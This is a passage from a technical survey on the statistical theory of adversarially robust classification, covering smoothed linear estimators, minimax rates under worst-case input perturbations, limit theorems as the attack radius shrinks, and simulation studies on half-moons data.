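In concurrent work, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020, *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*) obtained exact limits for adversarial training with a small penalty on large weights. They proved that for Euclidean attacks, in units where ‖μ‖ = 1, the limiting risk tends to the robust optimum as n/d goes to infinity. This holds for any training and test radii between 0 and 1, which makes sense with equal classes because the best direction is μ at every radius. Their theorem covers convex losses, which fail on some other distributions.

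At finite n/d, the training radius matters. For maximum-norm attacks, Taheri and colleagues found that the best training radius is typically larger than the test-time attack radius and increases as n/d gets smaller. Minimising the training objective at the true r is therefore not the best way to train on a small sample, even if it works in the limit.

### Dohmatob's smoothed estimator

Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, drops the assumption of normal classes. He considers linear functions w·x with ‖w‖\* = 1. With this scaling, the adversarial risk is the probability that the margin y(w·x) is at most r. (A margin of exactly r counts as an error.)

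Counting the training margins below r gives an objective that is flat except for sudden jumps, so its gradient is useless. Dohmatob replaces the jump with a smooth curve and minimises the average over the training examples of

Q((y(w·x) − r)/h).

Q falls from 1 to 0 and can be, for example, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds its argument. A larger bandwidth h makes the fall more gradual. At r = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the loss is 0.98 for a margin of 0.3 and 0.02 for a margin of 0.7, which is close to counting errors. At h = 1, the losses are 0.58 and 0.42, so the objective barely distinguishes a robust example from a vulnerable one.

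With this choice of Q, smoothing has the same effect as adding normal noise of standard deviation h to every margin, so a fixed h can lead to the wrong classifier. Suppose the means are ±(1, 1), the noise has standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, and r = 0.5 with Euclidean attacks. The best linear classifier uses almost only the second coordinate and has an adversarial risk below one in a million. At h = 1, the added noise hides the difference between the coordinates, and even with unlimited data the minimiser has an adversarial risk of about 5%. In a simulation with the same two standard deviations, Dohmatob found that a fixed h = 1 fails to reach the optimum. The same h causes no problem when both standard deviations are 0.1, because the noise is then the same in every direction.

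A small h makes the search harder, because the curvature of the objective can grow like 1/h². Dohmatob therefore lets h shrink as n grows. His consistency theorem has three conditions:

- d log n/n tends to 0, so d may grow, but more slowly than n.
- h tends to 0.
- No margin distribution is too concentrated. For every w with ‖w‖\* = 1, the probability that y(w·x) lies within t of any given value is at most η(t), where η(t) tends to 0 with t.

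The third condition holds for any fixed distribution in which each class has a density. With high probability, the excess over the best linear classifier is then at most of order

η(h√(log(1/h))) + Q(√(log(1/h))) + √(d log n/n),

for every attack radius. The first two terms are the cost of smoothing, and the third is the cost of a finite sample. If Q has an exponentially small tail and h shrinks fast enough, only the third term matters. For mixtures of normal distributions, h must shrink slightly faster than √(d log n/n).

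Apart from the logarithm, no better rate is possible without stronger assumptions, because √(d/n) is already optimal for ordinary linear classification. The cost of doing without those assumptions is considerable. For d = 20 and an excess of 0.01, with all constants set to 1, the rates give:

| Assumption | Order of the excess | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Well-separated classes | 1/n | 100 |
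| Normal classes | d/n | 2,000 |
| Margins not too concentrated | √(d log n/n) | 3 million |

Dohmatob attributes the first rate to a modified maximum-margin algorithm from *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), which also gives a lower bound for linear classifiers. In the lower-bound construction, the data lie on d parallel line segments, and the label changes once on each. The learner must locate every change using about n/d examples per segment, which leaves an error of order d/n.

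Robust ERM over linear classifiers would reach the √(d log n/n) rate without smoothing, since their patterns of adversarial error have a VC dimension of order d. Dohmatob adds an objective that gradient methods can be applied to. The objective isn't convex, and he guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, although in his experiments this was always the global minimum. His objection to adversarial pruning, that finding the largest separated subset is NP-hard, applies only with three or more labels.

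The theorem compares the learner with the best robust linear classifier, not with R\*(r), as Zhang and colleagues also point out. The two benchmarks are equal for equally likely normal classes with the same covariance. They can differ for other normal classes because Dohmatob's linear functions have no constant b, so every boundary passes through the origin. In the one-dimensional example with 80% positives, this fixes the threshold at 0 and raises the adversarial risk at r = 0.5 from 18.6% to 30.9%. The proof would probably need only small changes to include a constant.

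Adding a constant isn't enough when the best boundary is curved or broken. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over four small discs of radius 0.25, centred at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The first two discs are positive and the other two are negative. Inputs with opposite labels are at least 3.5 apart, so at r = 1 with Euclidean attacks R\*(r) is 0. But any straight boundary misclassifies at least a quarter of the inputs, and one through the origin misclassifies half. Dohmatob's estimator is consistent on this distribution by his definition, although its adversarial risk never falls below 0.5.

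## Optimal convergence rates for smooth distributions

The learner that divides the input space into cells can follow a curved boundary, unlike a linear classifier, but in two or more dimensions no single sample size works for every distribution at exactly radius r. A rate of convergence therefore requires some restriction on the distribution. The usual restrictions in nonparametric statistics limit how fast η changes and how many inputs have nearly tied labels.

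### Minimax rates, smoothness and margin

A learner's worst case is its highest expected excess risk over a family of distributions at a given sample size n. The minimax risk is the lowest worst case that any learner can achieve, and the minimax rate is how fast this risk falls as n grows, ignoring constants. Establishing the rate requires proving that some learner achieves it and that no learner can beat it.

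These minimax rates describe the excess risk averaged over training samples, so they don't come with a confidence level 1 − δ. Because the excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality gives a crude bound that does: with probability at least 95%, the excess risk is at most 20 times its mean.

The Hölder smoothness β limits how fast η changes. For β ≤ 1, the condition is

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖^β

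for a constant L and all inputs x and x′. For β between 1 and 2, the slope of η must satisfy the same kind of condition with exponent β − 1, and higher values of β restrict higher derivatives.

The margin exponent α limits how many inputs have nearly tied labels:

the probability that |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t is at most Ct^α for every t > 0.

If x is uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x, this probability is 2t for small t, so α = 1. If instead η(x) = 1/2 + s|s|/4 with s = 2x − 1, η is flat where it crosses 1/2, so the probability is 2√t and α = 1/2.

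Audibert and Tsybakov showed in 2007 that the minimax rate without an adversary is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

when the inputs have a density bounded above and away from 0, and αβ is at most d. With α = β = 1, this is n^(−1/2) in two dimensions and n^(−1/11) in twenty. Halving the excess in twenty dimensions takes 2,048 times as much data.

### An attack fixed in advance

*Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) studied two ways of moving a test input x. The first moves x a distance r in a random direction. If η(x) > 1/2, the second moves x to the point within distance r where η is lowest, and otherwise to the point where η is highest. Neither depends on the training sample, so neither can exploit the fitted classifier's mistakes.

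For β ≤ 1, the minimax excess over the Bayes risk is of the order of the larger of

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) and r^(β(1+α)),

and k-nearest neighbours achieves it with a suitable k. If η is smoother and has a non-zero slope at the boundary, both kinds of perturbation cost an amount of order r², but the second costs 2d times as much as the first. A random direction in many dimensions runs mostly parallel to the boundary. Xing and colleagues also found that adding the same random noise to the training data makes no difference to the leading term while r is small.

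A worst-case attack is more harmful than a fixed attack for two reasons. The first is that the worst-case adversary knows the label. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], η(x) = x and the classifier is the Bayes classifier. At a distance t < r from the decision boundary, the fixed attack flips the prediction whatever the label is. The two labels are almost equally likely there, so the flip raises the error probability by only 2t, and the overall error rises by 2r². A worst-case adversary moves the input only when that makes the prediction wrong, so every example within r of the boundary is misclassified and the overall error rises by r + r². At r = 0.05, the fixed attack raises the error by 0.005 and the worst-case attack raises it by 0.0525.

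The second reason is that a worst-case adversary can search the whole ball for a misclassified point, so the nearest-neighbour vote has to be right everywhere in the ball at once. This is why k had to grow faster than log n. Against a fixed attack, the vote only has to be right at one point for each test input.

The same analysis applies to unattacked data when a method relabels each training point by the vote of its k neighbours and then uses the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, as some do. Such a method classifies x by the k-nearest-neighbour vote at its nearest training point, which is about n^(−1/d) away. Xing and colleagues showed that, for smooth η, the resulting excess is of order n^(−2/d), which shrinks more slowly than the optimal n^(−4/(d+4)) when d > 4. With a million examples in ten dimensions and constants set to 1, the two values are 0.063 and 0.019.

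### Boundary susceptibility

Zhang and colleagues derived the rates for worst-case attacks. Their benchmark is again the ordinary Bayes risk, so the adversarial excess is

E(f, r) = R(f, r) − R\*(0),

and E(f, 0) is the ordinary excess. The boundary susceptibility B(f, r) is the probability that some point within r of a random input has a different predicted label from the input itself. It depends on the classifier and on where the inputs lie, but not on the labels. For every classifier and every distribution,

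(1/2)[E(f, 0) + B(f, r)] ≤ E(f, r) ≤ E(f, 0) + B(f, r).

The proof treats each input x separately. Let Δ = |η(x) − 1/2|, so the Bayes classifier errs at x with probability 1/2 − Δ.

If f assigns a single label to the ball around x, the attack can't change its prediction. The adversarial excess at x equals the ordinary excess, which is 0 if f agrees with the Bayes classifier and 2Δ if it doesn't. The susceptibility at x is 0, so both inequalities hold.

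If f takes both labels in the ball, the adversary always succeeds, so the error at x is 1 and the excess is 1/2 + Δ. The susceptibility at x is 1, and the ordinary excess is between 0 and 2Δ. Half the sum of the susceptibility and the ordinary excess is therefore at most 1/2 + Δ, and the full sum is at least 1, which is at least 1/2 + Δ. Averaging over x completes the proof.

Two earlier examples show that neither inequality can be improved. On the island distribution at r = 0.01, the classifier with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.5 has no ordinary excess, a susceptibility of 0.04 and an adversarial excess of 0.04. On the uniform ball with η = 1/2, the classifier that changes its label only at the centre has no ordinary excess, a susceptibility of 1 and an adversarial excess of 1/2.

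### A local polynomial classifier

To achieve the optimal rate, Zhang and colleagues divide the unit cube into boxes of side h. In each box, they use least squares to fit a polynomial of fixed degree to the labels, coded as 0 and 1. If the training points in a box can't determine the polynomial reliably, they use the constant 1/2 instead. The classifier predicts "positive" wherever the fitted value is at least 1/2.

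A polynomial of high enough degree approximates η in each box to within order h^β. Each box contains about nh^d training points, so random noise adds an error of order (nh^d)^(−1/2). If the total error in estimating η is e, the classifier typically disagrees with the Bayes classifier only where |η − 1/2| is below about e. Such inputs have probability of order e^α, and disagreeing on one raises its chance of misclassification by at most about 2e, so the ordinary excess risk is of order e^(1+α).

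For β ≤ 1, a count of boxes gives the susceptibility. Suppose h is large enough for the noise to be no larger than h^β. The decision boundary then passes almost only through boxes where |η − 1/2| is at most of order h^β. These boxes have a total volume of order h^(αβ), so there are at most about h^(αβ−d) of them. A polynomial of fixed degree has a boundary of area at most of order h^(d−1) in each box. The inputs within r of the boundary therefore have a total probability of order

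r × h^(d−1) × h^(αβ−d) = r h^(αβ−1).

If αβ < 1, this term grows as the boxes shrink, because the classifier follows more of the small fluctuations of η around 1/2. Balancing it against the approximation error h^(β(1+α)) gives h = r^(1/(β+1)). The best box size is therefore of order max(n^(−1/(2β+d)), r^(1/(β+1))).

Regression needs less smoothing than classification because a small move of the input changes a smooth function only slightly but can flip a label. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, estimate a smooth real-valued function when an adversary may move the inputs. They also use local polynomials, and their minimax rate is again the ordinary rate plus an attack term. The attack calls for boxes of order r in regression, compared with r^(1/(β+1)) in classification. With β = 1, r = 0.01 and constants set to 1, the box size is 0.01 in regression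 and 0.1 in classification. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) gives minimax bounds for estimators that fit every training point exactly. Zhang and colleagues cite it as showing that such estimators can be suboptimal even under small attacks.

### Erasing or keeping a small region

The lower bound uses a version of the island example. In this version, η is above 1/2 on an interval except in a dip of width about h, where it falls below 1/2 by about h^β, as deep as the smoothness condition allows.

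A classifier with one label on the whole interval ignores the dip. It is wrong on a region of width h, where each error adds about h^β to the excess, so its ordinary excess is of order h^(β+1). A classifier that keeps the dip changes label within the interval, which makes inputs of probability at least of order r susceptible. Every classifier therefore has a loss of at least the smaller of h^(β+1) and r, up to constants. These two quantities are equal at h = r^(1/(β+1)).

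The margin condition limits the number of dips. Inputs with |η − 1/2| of at most h^β can have a total probability of order h^(αβ), and each dip uses up about h, so there is room for about h^(αβ−1) dips. When αβ < 1, the total cost is

r × h^(αβ−1) = r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

For example, with β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.0001, the dips have width 0.01. Ten of them fit, and together they add about 0.001 to the risk. The argument does not depend on the training sample, so even a learner that knows η exactly incurs this added risk.

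### The rate and its phases

The two bounds match. The minimax excess over the Bayes risk is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r),

where the attack term ψ(r) has three forms:

| Condition | ψ(r) | Decrease when r falls from 0.01 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) | 5.6-fold (for β = 1, α = 1/2) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r log(e/r) | 7.1-fold |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | r | 10-fold |

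In the last case, even a single unavoidable label change contributes a term of order r. The logarithm in the middle case comes from a function that oscillates around 1/2 faster and faster near a point. About log(1/r) different sizes of its dips are worth keeping, and each size contributes a term of order r.

Zhang and colleagues also allow η to be smoother in some coordinates than in others. The ordinary term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, and the attack term depends only on the smallest. If d = 2, α = 1/2 and the smoothness is 1/2 in both coordinates, the rate is n^(−1/4) + r^(1/2). Raising the smoothness of one coordinate to 2 improves the first term to n^(−1/3) but leaves the second unchanged.

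The attack begins to dominate at the radius where the two terms are equal. For αβ < 1, that radius is n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)). With d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2, a million examples and constants again set to 1, it is 0.0001. The fixed attack of Xing and colleagues would not affect the rate until r reached 0.01.

### Choosing the box size from data

The best box size depends on β, which the user doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues set aside about n/log n examples and use the rest to fit one classifier for each combination of side lengths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, with no side shorter than r. They then pick the classifier with the fewest adversarial errors at radius r on the held-out examples.

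Choosing among N classifiers with m held-out examples gives an expected excess over the Bayes risk of at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term of order

(log(2N)/m)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

A similar bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the held-out examples, with log(2N/δ) in place of log(2N). At α = 1 the exponent is 2/3, which is better than the 1/2 from Hoeffding's inequality. The exponent improves because a good candidate under attack makes the same errors on most examples as the Bayes classifier does without an attack, so the difference between their error counts has a small variance. When αβ < d, the term with this exponent is smaller than the ordinary rate, and the selected classifier achieves the minimax rate even if β is unknown. Peng and Yang's adaptive method for regression loses up to a logarithmic factor.

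With a million examples, the procedure holds out about 72,000 and compares at most 21 candidates in one dimension and 231 in two. In ten dimensions, there can be 30 million candidates. The full method, ALPHA (Adversarial Local Polynomial classification with Holdout Aggregation), repeats the selection over several random splits and takes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues tested it in simulations and on breast-cancer data.

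### The price of ordinary accuracy

A learner tuned for ordinary accuracy uses smaller boxes and keeps more dips, which makes it more vulnerable. To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues require the expected ordinary excess to be at most ε for every distribution in the family. For β ≤ 1, αβ < 1 and any ε that a learner can achieve, the attack term becomes

- r^(αβ) if ε is at most r^(β(1+α))
- r ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) if ε is between r^(β(1+α)) and r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))
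- r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), the same as without a constraint, if ε is larger still.

In their example, d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2). The best ordinary rate is n^(−1/2). Without an accuracy constraint, the minimax adversarial excess is of order r^(3/4) = n^(−3/8). If the learner must also have the best ordinary rate, ε is a constant times n^(−1/2), which falls in the middle range. The adversarial excess is then of order

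n^(−1/2) × n^(1/6) = n^(−1/3).

The ratio between the two is n^(1/24). At n = 1,000,000, that is 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. With every constant set to 1, the orders of magnitude are:

| Tuned for | Box size | Ordinary excess | Adversarial excess at r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Robustness | 0.032 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |

The smaller boxes keep about 10 dips, each adding 0.001 to the excess risk, while the larger ones keep about 5.6. The ratio grows very slowly, reaching 2 at about 17 million examples and 10 only at 10^24, so unknown constants could easily matter more at realistic sample sizes. Both excess risks tend to 0 here because r shrinks as n grows.

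If r stays fixed, the loss remains even for large n. A learner with the best ordinary rate then has a worst-case adversarial excess of order r^(αβ). With the same α and β, this is 0.1 at r = 0.01, compared with 0.032 without the constraint.

### Why the rate doesn't prove robust consistency

At a fixed r, the upper bound on the excess over the Bayes risk tends to a constant times ψ(r), not to 0. The best possible classifier also has an excess of order ψ(r) on the worst distribution in the family, but two classifiers whose excesses have the same order can still have different risks. On other distributions, the robust optimum can be much closer to the Bayes risk.

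ALPHA doesn't always converge to the robust optimum. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], η(x) = 0.46 + 0.2x and r = 0.1. The Bayes classifier changes its label at x = 0.2, and the Bayes risk is 0.432. Since η is a straight line, the fitted polynomials converge to it for every box size. All the candidates, and therefore ALPHA, converge to the Bayes classifier, whose adversarial risk is 0.534.

The classifier that labels every input positive has an adversarial risk of 0.44, the lowest possible. Any classifier that uses both labels makes at least 10% of inputs susceptible, which puts its adversarial risk at least 0.05 above the Bayes risk. ALPHA's adversarial risk therefore stays 0.094 above the robust optimum, however large the sample. Adding the two constant classifiers to the list of candidates would fix this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence to R\*(r) in general.

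Liu and colleagues do compare adversarially trained neural networks with a robust benchmark, though only over smooth functions and the networks themselves. They limit the size of the weights, so that moving an input by r can change the network's output by at most a known multiple of r. For surrogate losses with a bounded slope, such as the hinge loss, their bound on the excess surrogate risk is of order

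n^(−β/(2d+3β)) + r n^(−(d+3β−1)/(2d+3β)),

up to a logarithmic factor, where β is the smoothness of the benchmark functions. This tends to 0 at a fixed r, provided that training finds the exact minimiser. Their bound for classification error, given earlier, does not.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the classification bound also requires |η(x) − 1/2| to exceed some fixed c > 0 at every input. If η is continuous on the whole cube, it can never cross 1/2, so a constant classifier is optimal at every radius. A non-constant classifier can be necessary only if η is discontinuous or the inputs lie in separate regions.

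## Limit theorems for a growing sample and a shrinking attack radius

The minimax rates have one term for the finite sample and one for the attack, so the excess over the Bayes risk vanishes only if n grows and r shrinks. Other work takes these limits separately, and the target depends on which limit it takes:

| Limit | Classifier that should converge | Target |
|---|---|---|
| n grows, r stays fixed | the one learned from the sample | robust Bayes-optimal classifier at r |
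| r shrinks, distribution known | robust Bayes-optimal classifier at r | Bayes classifier |
| n grows and r shrinks | the one learned from the sample | Bayes classifier |

Robust consistency concerns only the limit in which r stays fixed.

### A central limit theorem for the optimal risk

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* gives central limit theorems for estimating the lowest adversarial risk from a sample when the attack radius r is fixed. They show that the estimate's error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution as the sample size n grows.

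The adversary in these theorems maximises the error rate minus the average penalty for moving inputs. Moving an input a distance u carries a penalty of (u/r)^p, for some p > 1. The adversary never moves an input farther than r, because the penalty would exceed 1 and an error adds only 1. Moving an input by r/2 carries a penalty of 0.25 if p = 2 and about 0.001 if p = 10. As p grows, the model approaches the usual one, in which the adversary can move inputs up to a distance r without penalty.

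Let V be the adversary's payoff against the best classifier, which may randomise, and let V_n be the same quantity computed on the sample. V_n is therefore the best value achievable on the training data, not the test error of a trained classifier. The theorem says that

√n (V_n − E[V_n]) tends to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²,

where E[V_n] is the average of V_n over samples. To find σ², take each example's highest error probability under attack, minus the cost of the attack, when the classifier is optimal. The variance of this number across examples is σ². Since the number lies between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. With 10,000 examples, V_n therefore has a standard deviation of at most about 0.005, whatever the dimension.

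The theorem requires these numbers to be unique. For two classes, they are unique if each class has a density and a connected support, and if an optimal attack leaves some examples unpaired with the other class. The last condition always holds when one class is more likely than the other. The island distribution fails the connectedness condition because its positives lie on both sides of the negatives.

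Replacing σ with the standard deviation σ̂ of the same numbers on the sample gives the 95% confidence interval V_n ± 1.96σ̂/√n. If V_n = 0.12, σ̂ = 0.3 and n = 10,000, the interval runs from 0.114 to 0.126.

This interval is for E[V_n] rather than V. The best classifier for a sample fits that sample's random variation, so E[V_n] is at most V. In three or more dimensions, the paper's estimates bound the gap only by order n^(−1/d), which can be far larger than the interval's width. V_n − 1.645σ̂/√n still works as a lower bound, since in large samples it is below V with probability at least about 95%. It is then also below R\*(r), because the usual adversary does at least as much damage as a penalized one.

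The paper gets a two-sided interval by blurring the sample, adding random noise with a smooth density to the inputs. The optimum for the blurred sample then has normal errors of order 1/√n around the optimum for the blurred distribution. The noise doesn't shrink as n grows, so the interval is for the optimum of the blurred distribution, not the original one.

Estimating the optimal risk is much easier than finding a classifier that attains it. The paper shows that the risk of the classifier that is optimal on the sample exceeds V by at most order n^(−1/d) on average, when d is at least 3 and the inputs have a finite third moment. With a million examples in 20 dimensions and constants set to 1, this bound is 0.5, while V_n fluctuates by about 0.001.

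### Why the usual adversary is harder

The theorems exclude the usual adversary, for which convergence can fail. In the earlier example of two parallel segments exactly 2r apart, randomly sampled points with opposite labels are always slightly more than 2r apart, so the lowest adversarial risk on the sample is 0 for every n, although R\*(r) is 0.4.

In the three-class example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, the lowest risk drops from 2/3 to 1/3 once the third class is too far out to reach the point where all three can meet. If the third class then moves back towards its original position, the distributions converge to the original one. Until the third class arrives, only the first two classes can reach the meeting point, and an optimal classifier must give the third class probability 0 there. The paper's optimal classifier for the original distribution gives each class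 probability 1/3 at that point, so the optimal classifiers for the moved distributions don't converge to it.

The paper also claims that every optimal classifier for the original distribution must give each class probability 1/3 at the meeting point. This is too strong, because answering "class 1" everywhere also has a risk of 2/3. Every optimal classifier for a moved distribution is also optimal for the original one, because its lowest probabilities of answering correctly on the first two classes add up to 1. Those two classes alone give it an accuracy of 1/3.

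The example therefore doesn't rule out three-class robust consistency, which compares risks and not classifiers. But it shows that the optimal risk on a sample can be a poor estimate of R\*(r). The paper proves that the optimal risk can jump up in the limit but not down, so the error goes in only one direction. When the adversary's cost is strictly convex, the jump disappears. The optimal classifiers for growing samples then have a subsequence that converges at every point to an optimal classifier, for any number of classes.

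### Hausdorff convergence as the radius shrinks

Now suppose that we know the distribution and let the attack radius r tend to 0. Morris and Murray (2024) proved in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that the positive region of the robust Bayes-optimal classifier converges in Hausdorff distance to that of the Bayes classifier.

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the Bayes classifier's positive region is everything above 0.5. Adding a sliver from 0.1 to 0.1001 to that region changes the label of only 0.01% of inputs, but the Hausdorff distance between the old and new regions is 0.4. An adversary with attack radius r = 0.01 can use the sliver to attack about 2% of inputs. Earlier convergence results controlled only the share of inputs on which two classifiers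 disagree, so they did not rule out such slivers.

Morris and Murray assume that the class densities are continuous and bounded and that the Bayes classifier is essentially unique. In their proof, they consider a ball of radius R in which the density of negatives exceeds that of positives by at least δ, and suppose that a robustly optimal classifier labels some point near the centre as positive.

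1. Relabelling the whole ball negative would reduce the ordinary error by at least δ times the volume of its positive part. It would also create a new boundary, which costs at most order rR^(d−1) under attack. Since the classifier is optimal, the positive part has a volume of at most order rR^(d−1)/δ.
2. Such a small volume must leave some thin shell inside the ball almost empty. Relabelling only the part within that shell creates a cheaper boundary, so the positive part there has a volume of order r².
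3. After d such steps, the points that are positive or within r of a positive point have a volume of order r^(d+1) in a smaller ball.
4. But a single positive point already has a volume of order r^d within distance r of it, which is a contradiction when r is small.

Within any bounded part of the input space, the two classifiers can therefore disagree only near the Bayes boundary. If ties allow more than one Bayes classifier, the robust boundary ends up between the boundaries of the smallest and largest Bayes-optimal positive regions.

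### How far the boundary moves

The repeated cutting shows that the distance is at most of order r^(1/(d+2)), which is a weak bound in high dimensions. With r = 0.01, d = 20 and a constant of 1, the bound is 0.81. Morris and Murray expected the true order to be r.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved that the distance is at most of order

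- √r if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not cusps
- r if the boundary is smooth, with a normal direction that changes at a bounded rate.

Both bounds also require the two class densities to be continuous, and Lipschitz near the boundary. The difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. For attacks that don't use Euclidean distance, the smoothness condition depends on the norm, and under maximum-norm attacks some polygons count as smooth.

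Suppose the optimal positive region extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region. Removing a ball of radius s near the tip reduces the robust risk by order D per unit of volume, because negatives outnumber positives by about D there. The new boundary adds about rd/s per unit of volume. Since the region is optimal, D is at most of order rd/s. Near a corner, the ball fits on the correct side of the Bayes boundary only if s is at most about D, so D is at most of order √(dr). Near a smooth boundary, s can stay fixed as r shrinks, so D is at most of order dr.

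The two normal classes with μ = σ = 1 and 80% positives show that the order r can't be improved. The robust threshold is −0.693/(1 − r), which is about 0.007 from the Bayes threshold at r = 0.01 and 0.077 from it at r = 0.1. The difference in risk is much smaller, with the Bayes classifier's adversarial risk about 0.04 percentage points above the optimum at r = 0.1, compared with 2.2 points at r = 0.5. For distributions like this one, a learner that converges to the Bayes classifier is nearly optimal when r is small.

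### Both limits together

Morris and colleagues also prove a version for samples. Their classifier labels only the n sample points and minimises the number of adversarial errors, where the adversary can move an example only to another sample point less than r away.

If r is too small for the sample, this method fits the noise in the labels. When no two sample points are within r of each other, giving every point its own observed label produces no adversarial errors, so a wrong label deep inside the positive region stays wrong. With a larger r, neighbouring points with different labels add to the adversarial error, which has a smoothing effect like a vote among neighbours. The radius therefore has to shrink slowly compared with the spacing of the data.

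For d > 2, the theorem requires (log n/n)^(1/d) to be less than a small constant times

- r^(3/2) if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz
- r^(2+κ), for any fixed κ > 0, if it is smooth.

The sample minimiser is then within order √r or order r of the Bayes region, the same as when the distribution is known. This fails with probability at most of order n^(−α/2) for any α above 2, though a larger α requires a smaller constant. The confidence level therefore rises with n, and the user can't set it separately.

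Ignoring constants and logarithms, a smooth boundary requires about r^(−2d) examples in d dimensions. At r = 0.1, that is a million examples in three dimensions and 10^40 in twenty. Morris and colleagues expected about r^(−d) to be enough, because that many examples put data in every ball of radius r. They attribute the difference to a technical step that controls the irregular edges of the sample minimiser's regions.

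The theorem also assumes that both classes have a density above a positive constant throughout a bounded region. Every input therefore has an uncertain label, which excludes separated classes. If r stays fixed while n grows, the bound on the distance to the Bayes classifier stays at order r, so the theorem doesn't establish convergence to the robust optimum.

### Which Bayes classifier a network selects

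When many inputs have tied labels, there are many Bayes classifiers, and a small attack can affect which of them the robust optima approach. A classifier's adversarial risk at attack radius r equals its ordinary error plus the share of examples that it classifies correctly but that lie within r of its decision boundary. For small r, this share is roughly r times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data. Bungert and Stinson proved in 2024 that, as r tends to 0, a subsequence of the robust optima converges to a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted boundary length.

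Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this to trained networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. A network produces a score rather than a label, so total variation replaces boundary length. The total variation of a score f is the average over inputs of ‖∇f(x)‖\*, the dual norm of its gradient, so it measures how steeply the score changes. For maximum-norm attacks, a small total variation favours scores that change along only a few coordinates.

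The training objective is the average loss plus two penalties. The first is the average amount by which an adversary of radius r can push the score in the wrong direction. The second is weight decay, λ times half the sum of the squared weights. Apart from weight decay, the objective is exactly that of adversarial training if the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is the absolute difference between score and label. For most other losses, it is a variant of adversarial training.

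As n grows, r must tend to 0 on a schedule that satisfies three conditions:

- (log n)^(3/2)/(r√n) tends to 0.
- 1/(r√m) tends to 0, so the network must widen faster than 1/r².
- λ/r tends to a positive constant α.

With probability 1, a subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a function that minimises the expected loss. Among these minimisers, the limit has the smallest sum of total variation and α times the Barron norm, so it doesn't necessarily have the least total variation. The Barron norm is the least weight decay penalty needed to represent the function with an unlimited number of units.

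One valid schedule is m = n and r = λ = n^(−1/3). Convergence may be very slow, because (log n)^(3/2)/(r√n) is still about 5 at n = 10^6 and falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10^13.

The theorem assumes that some function with a finite Barron norm minimises the expected loss, and such functions are continuous. With the absolute loss, the best score is 1 where positives are more likely and 0 where negatives are more likely. A continuous score can achieve this only if the two regions are separated by a strip where both classes are equally likely. The theorem by Morris and colleagues excludes such strips, so the two results cover different distributions. With the cross-entropy loss, no strip is needed, but the minimiser is unique, so there is no choice between minimisers for the penalties to influence.

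Lunk and colleagues also assume that training reaches the global minimum of the objective, or comes so close that the remaining gap shrinks faster than r. On the schedule above, r is 0.01 at a million examples, so the gap would have to be well below 0.01. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent gets that close.

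## Simulations in which the distribution is known

A simulation can measure how close a learner gets to the robust optimum with a given number of training points, say 600. Limit theorems and minimax rates leave out the constants needed to calculate this distance. The experimenter chooses a distribution, draws training samples of increasing size, and compares each trained classifier with the robust optimum for that distribution.

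These simulations only work if the experimenter can find the optimum. In one dimension, Frank gives a procedure that finds every robust Bayes-optimal classifier for a family of well-behaved distributions. According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020), the general problem is NP-hard even when the full distribution is known, though normally distributed classes and mixtures of Bernoulli variables are exceptions. With two labels and a short list of possible inputs, a matching algorithm finds the optimum quickly, so the difficulty must come from additional labels or from distributions too large to list.

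Most simulations therefore use one or two dimensions, where an experimenter can check practically every point the adversary could reach. A grid with spacing 0.01 has about 10,000 points in the unit square but about 10^20 in a ten-dimensional unit cube. A two-dimensional test can show that a method fails or illustrate a theorem. We can't infer from it how many examples the same method needs on images, because for some distributions that number grows exponentially with the dimension.

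### Half-moons

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) tested their consistency theorems on half-moons, a standard dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, one for each class. They compared the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which the theorems cover, with a histogram rule outside the theorems' scope. The adversary could change each coordinate by up to r. For both rules, they could determine exactly whether the adversary could reach a misclassified point, so the results don't depend on the strength of an attack algorithm.

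As the training sample grew, the astuteness approached these values:

| Data | Pruning | Attack radius | 1-nearest-neighbour | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | none | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Normal noise, standard deviation 0.08 | at r = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

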